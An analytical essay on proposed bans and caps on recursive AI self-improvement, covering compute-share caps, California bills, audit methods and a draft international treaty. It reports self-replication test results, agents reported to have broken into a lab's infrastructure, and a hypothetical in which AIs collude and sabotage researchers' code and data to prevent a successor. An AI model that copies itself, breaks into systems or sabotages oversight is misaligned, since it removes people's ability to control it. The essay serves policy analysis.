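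The IDAIS demand for human *assistance* would require companies to keep people in the work on purpose as agents need less help. If a rule requires only a signature, regulators could check whether reviewers scrutinize the work before signing by measuring how often they reject it, or by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### People, tasks or speed

Most of the proposals draw the line at human involvement. That line is easy to explain and could let engineers keep their tools, but it governs who is in charge without limiting the pace of AI development. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, progress will still accelerate, with the gains compounding, if people set the direction and Claude does the rest. This could happen with a human fully approving every step.

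In December 2025 Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two AI researchers at Meta, argued for "co-improvement", in which developers train and test AI for its ability to do research with people, from the first idea to the experiment. They thought fully autonomous self-improvement was dangerous and might take a long time to achieve. They expected co-improvement to be both safer and faster, since people and machines have different strengths and the people would learn along the way. If they are right that it is faster, companies would not need a ban to make them choose it.

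That is also doubtful, because the partnership is useful only as long as people add something. Judging by Anthropic's figures, people seem to contribute less each year to carrying out experiments, though they still contribute a good deal to choosing them. Once human partners slow the work down, a company in a race has a reason to drop them, and co-improvement would then need a rule that keeps them involved. Weston and Foerster also want to accelerate AI research, so their proposal offers little reassurance to someone whose main fear is a fast takeoff, even if people take part in it.

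A legislator could instead list the tasks that AI may not do. OpenAI sorts its agents' work with a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. If the law required only that people decide what to work on, OpenAI could probably comply today without changing much, and AI would continue to help improve AI. If the law also required people to do the building, it would outlaw the way Anthropic produces most of its code. Research on making AI safe involves the same tasks, so the law would restrict that too. The agents in the April experiment were doing safety research, and OpenAI gives automated safety work as one of its reasons for wanting an automated researcher.

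A line based on how much AI speeds up AI development comes closest to what people fear, and it doesn't restrict harmless assistants. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its critical level at either fully automated research or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

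But people already disagree about whether a company has reached a doubling. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than twofold. A private version of that report was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, with a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has now passed the full threshold. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the data alone can't settle the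 question, and much depends on who decides.

A legislator would also have to say *what* must not double. Suppose half of all progress comes from bigger training runs and half from better methods, and that compute keeps growing as before. Better methods must then arrive three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If methods account for two-thirds of progress, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for uncertainty with a range of two to three. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also compute for experiments, and in Cotra's simple model the two count equally:

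rate of finding better methods = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, labour has to speed up by the square of the overall gain, so a gain of two to three times requires a labour speed-up of four to nine times. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. These figures depend on rough assumptions, though Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. The same laboratory could truthfully report a speed-up of two or ten times in the same month, depending on whether it measured the overall gain or the labour speed-up.

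Thresholds attached to a single model also fall short, because a developer can shift work to other models. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra model after early signs that it had critical hacking abilities. The following week, the chips allotted to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, fell by 59%. OpenAI found that a rise in work on other models offset about 85% of that drop. A limit on acceleration would therefore have to cover the whole research programme.

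Acceleration is a poor basis for criminal law because no engineer can tell whether today's change to the training code will push the company past a twofold acceleration. It is a better basis for licensing. A regulator could require real human direction in all frontier training and halt a company only when outside evaluators measure a sharp acceleration.

### Copying in a test and surviving outside one

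Self-replication is easier to define than self-improvement, since an extra copy either exists or doesn't. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two AI systems could already replicate themselves. They gave each model the software tools to operate a computer, told it to replicate itself and counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy was running. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in nine. The group's follow-up study in March 2025 found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

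The models copied themselves because the researchers told them to, so the experiments tested ability and provide little evidence of whether an AI would try it unasked. Ability alone could be enough to cross the line in the IDAIS wording. But both original models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download the files that make them up, and copying such files onto a machine that the experimenter has supplied is a routine job for a system administrator.

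In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute released RepliBench, which divides self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover getting money and computing power, getting hold of a model's files, setting up a copy and keeping it running. With ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. It could rent computers and take files from weakly protected systems, but it had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that no model it tested was yet a credible threat. In December 2025 it put the best models' success rate on its replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023.

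To survive outside a test, an agent would have to complete every step in sequence. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. An escaped copy of a leading model would also need expensive chips for as long as it ran, and whoever was paying for them might notice. But an agent can try more than once, and with an open-weight model it can skip the hardest step, stealing the files, because they are already public. Defenders outside a test may also be less alert than people assume. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it shut down part of its training system. OpenAI's account doesn't describe any agent copying itself, but breaking into a real company's systems is one of the steps that the tests had only simulated.

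## Could a ban be enforced, and would it make AI safer?

Inspectors could find a large training run much more easily than automated research. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a data centre that holds that many is hard to hide. Automated AI research happens inside a company and uses the same chips and coding tools as permitted work. To catch a breach, an inspector would have to find out who or what designed an experiment, what it was for and whether the result went into the next model.

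*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that a company can use a model for AI research without ever releasing it, so rules that apply only when a model is released miss that research. But according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), some provisions of the EU's AI Act seem to cover models that companies use only internally, and others seem to concern AI research specifically.

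### What each method can miss

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research, some of which are not yet ready for use. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers have proposed an international halt to developing superintelligence.

Chips are the easiest thing to track, because only a handful of companies make advanced ones. Records of sales and deliveries can show how much compute a company has, but not how the company uses it. They can also miss small experiments. About half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came from work on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Larger tests are easier to spot, and researchers need them because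 many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale.

Compute reports would list how many chip-hours a company spent on each purpose. An outsider can check the total against chip records and electricity bills, but the company decides how to label each experiment's purpose.

Resident auditors could question those labels. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes the same for AI companies. But a reactor's design rarely changes, while engineers at an AI company rewrite its code all day, and Anthropic's own reviewers already struggle to keep up. Auditors would probably need AI to read the code for them. Scher suggests an AI reviewer that reports only violations, which would protect trade secrets. Somebody would have to make sure that it saw all the code, that nobody could trick it and that it wasn't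 sabotaging the check.

*Comprehension Audits* proposes that auditors instead check whether the company's staff still understand the research. If they don't, the company would have to stop until it fixed the problem and passed another check. Auditors wouldn't have to classify every experiment, but a company could pass even if its research were advancing very fast.

Logs of internal model use are probably the best evidence of automation, because they can record what people asked an agent to do and what it ran. They miss any model running outside the logging system. They can also leave the purpose unclear, since a request to speed up a calculation might serve customers, the next model or both. Regulators could check the logs by testing new models for gains that the declared research doesn't explain.

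People inside a company know what a project is for, so Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But automation reduces the number of people who could report a secret project, so one with five employees and ten thousand AI agents has only five potential whistleblowers.

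Liability works after the fact. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor models in testing, which then broke into systems at Hugging Face and elsewhere, according to Focal News. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, and the threat of one gives companies a financial reason to be careful. But lawsuits do little about a breach that has not yet hurt anyone, and a large enough catastrophe would cause more damage than any company could pay for.

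### California's speed limit

On 7 December 2026 Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which relies mainly on companies reporting their compute use. Focal News reported that day that the act would cap the share of compute a company may spend on RSI and make it wait before using a new model internally to train other models. Companies would publish monthly reports on how much compute goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services would revise the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Becker said the rules would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which he did not name, and that the cost of the evaluators was undecided.

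Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), published the next day, describes the limits as powers that the office could use once AI progress was found to threaten security or developers' control. On that account, the limits would not bind companies until an official decided to use them, whereas a standing cap would apply from the start.

The cap's effect depends on what counts as self-improvement. A company with 100,000 chips and a 10% cap might use 50,000 chips to serve customers, 20,000 to train its next model, 12,000 for experiments that AI agents design, 8,000 for experiments that people design and AI codes, and 10,000 for safety research.

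| What the company counts as self-improvement | Chips counted | All chips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments that agents design | 12,000 | 100,000 | 12% |
| Experiments that agents design, after it relabels a third of them as safety research | 8,000 | 100,000 | 8% |
| Experiments that agents design, after it rents 30,000 more chips for customers | 12,000 | 130,000 | 9.2% |
| All experiments that AI designs or codes | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20% |
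| All experiments that AI designs or codes, plus training the next model | 40,000 | 100,000 | 40% |

The company does the same research in every row. Evaluators with full access could catch crude relabelling quite easily. After the change in the second row, 4,000 of the 14,000 chips listed under safety are doing something else. If all the experiments were the same size, a random sample of 20 from that list would miss all the mislabelled ones only about once in 800 tries. Experiments that belong in both categories are harder to judge. Work on making a model follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and more useful as a researcher.

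If a cap limited only the *share* of compute spent on self-improvement, a company could double that work by renting enough chips to double its total compute. Better auditing wouldn't prevent this, but a cap on the chip-hours spent on self-improvement would. Either cap would apply to the whole company, so shifting work between models, as OpenAI did in August, would not avoid it.

The waiting period looks easier to enforce than the cap. An auditor needs the date the model was ready and the date it first worked on a successor, and the logs should show both. A three-month wait would also directly slow the feedback loop by limiting each company to at most about four generations a year. Companies could try to avoid the wait by calling each new model an update of the old one, so the law would have to define how much extra training makes a model new.

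Quarterly revision would let the state correct such mistakes. But a company that doubled its pace of improvement would make what used to be six months of progress between reviews, and the emergency office would need staff who could understand that progress.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that the California package included a "temporary moratorium" on self-improving AI. According to Focal News, the moratorium is in a bill from State Senator Jerry McNerney, also a Democrat, and not in Becker's. Another McNerney measure would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported the same day that the Assure Act would put auditors inside the companies.

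California has already started building the outside checks that these bills need. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In November, he recommended mandatory independent testing from training through deployment, an emergency power to shut down dangerous models, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

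### An agreement between states

California can't regulate a laboratory in Beijing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI that would bind the United States and China. The two countries would lead a coalition that would restrict chips, training and some research until AI development could proceed safely, which might take decades. The treaty goes much further than the international institution that 22 political leaders called for in September 2026.

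The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Some models already in use took more than the upper limit to train, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. An H100 can do very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that rate, 16 of them would take two weeks to complete a run of 10²² operations and four years to complete one of 10²⁴.

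Those limits would become less effective if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which 16 unmonitored chips could finish in two weeks, would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ operations today. If AI doubled the pace of research, this would take about two years. The treaty would therefore ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest banned research.

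The proposal is partly out of date. Its drafters wanted to stop before anyone had trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research. After that point, they wrote, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which requires more invasive inspection. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that the leading companies are already partway to that point. A treaty signed now would need the logs and resident auditors that the drafters hoped largely to avoid.

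The drafters accept that the treaty would mean giving up some useful AI and the United States' lead, and that it would risk leaking secrets. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Rivals and secret projects

The most common objection is that rivals, especially in China, would continue developing the banned systems. MIRI's own researchers largely agree that this would happen under a national ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

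The best reply to this objection is that it supports a joint ban, which may be in each side's interest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by building the AI whatever the other does, so promises are worthless without penalties. In what game theorists call a stag hunt, each country would most like both to stop and builds only because it fears that the other is building, so both will stop if each can see that the other has. The law professor Peter Salib suggested in 2024 that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did the same fits that description. Governments have given less sign that they would do likewise, and President Trump opposes controls on AI altogether. The objection is therefore much stronger against a state or national ban than against a treaty, though a modest cap would reduce the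 lead less than a full stop would.

A ban could also drive research into secrecy, where nobody would test the models or report accidents. The experiments on fewer than eight chips show that secret research is possible. Scher replies that most people obey the law and that investors avoid illegal work, and estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, a figure Scher calls speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, even at 10% the hundredfold gain in efficiency would take about 42 years instead of four. But the estimate is about people and money, and a secret project could replace the researchers it can't hire with copies of an AI model, so Scher's reply gets weaker as automation improves. A government running its own secret programme would also have little fear of prosecution.

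### Safety research and timing

A broad ban would also stop AI from doing safety research of the kind agents did in Anthropic's April experiment. Scher and colleagues concede that automating safety research might work if companies were much more careful than they are now. But they argue that an early system may be too weak to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, while a system strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. They add that people would have to trust the system's answer before knowing whether the system itself was aligned.

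That is a good argument against relying on automated safety research, but a weaker argument for banning it entirely. Existing models could work on safety under supervision while the law limited their use in building stronger ones. According to the second account of Becker's bill, the emergency office could require companies to use part of their compute to reduce risks. However, any such exemption would allow the relabelling described in the table above.

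A ban would bind developers before an AI escapes human control, just as nuclear law binds the people who run a reactor. Some critics call a ban pointless because an escaped AI won't obey it. They are right that it won't, so timing matters. A ban that takes effect only after a dangerous system exists would need someone able to shut that system down, and neither a court nor an emergency office can recall copies on machines it can't find.

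Others doubt that runaway improvement is close enough to justify a ban. Experts disagree, and independent forecasts cited by Scher and colleagues put the automation of AI research between 2028 and 2033. *Comprehension Audits* cites a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. They were sceptical about defining a red line for it, and one warned that the more concrete the line, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway improvement that people fear.

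MIRI's researchers answer that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so governments should set limits early. This argument is unconvincing because a halt that might last decades would be a heavy burden. A limit that takes effect only when measured progress passes a threshold would be less of a burden if the sceptics are right, but it needs a trustworthy measurement, and estimates of Anthropic's acceleration still differ widely.

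### Would AI choose to improve itself?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, questions whether capable AI would start the process at all. Salib, who teaches at the University of Houston, turns the usual argument for AI danger around. If a smarter AI with different goals threatens the people who build it, it also threatens an AI that builds it. The argument has three premises:

1. An AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the improved version.
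2. Such an AI would probably recognise the danger.
3. AIs that recognised it could act together to prevent improvement.

Salib supports the first premise with a hypothetical AI that learns to make paper clips by bending metal. In training, it comes to value bending for its own sake. It then builds a better successor, which discovers that casting paper clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but it competes with the first AI for metal. Rewriting its own code would carry the same risk, because the AI can't read its own learned goals well enough to preserve them.

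For the second premise, Salib considers the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk and aligning its successors. An AI that sees the risk before it can align its successors holds off on improving itself until it has solved alignment, while one that learns alignment first has no reason to stop. Salib thinks seeing the risk is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, since most people can follow the argument for AI danger, few can advance the field and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

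The first premise holds only for an AI with lasting goals that it wants to protect. An AI that just does the task in front of it has no such goals for a successor to threaten. Salib can fairly reply that the classic argument for self-improvement makes the same assumption, so anyone who rejects the assumption must reject both arguments. The second premise has some support, because GPT-4 could explain the risks in 2024, when it was still poor at AI research, but explaining a risk is different from acting on it. Claude now helps to build its successors every day, and Anthropic's progress has sped up. This doesn't refute the prediction, because people direct the work and the AI doesn't get to choose.

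The third premise is the weakest. Salib suggests that AIs could learn to trust each other by showing their code, but the first premise depends on an AI's goals being unreadable in its code. If AIs learned to read each other's goals, they would also be much closer to aligning their successors, and would lose their reason not to build them. Exact copies might still be able to predict one another, and a small group of AIs would find it easier to cooperate than rival states do. But if a model refused to help, its company could train another that was willing to.

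Even if Salib is right, the argument barely applies to the proposed bans, which mostly target companies that use AI to build better AI. Salib sets that case aside, calling such tool-like systems "a serious danger" that people should scrutinise closely. An AI that resisted improvement would not necessarily be safe either. Salib imagines such systems corrupting researchers' data and adding bugs to their code to stop them from building a successor, and a company whose AI did that would already have lost control of it.
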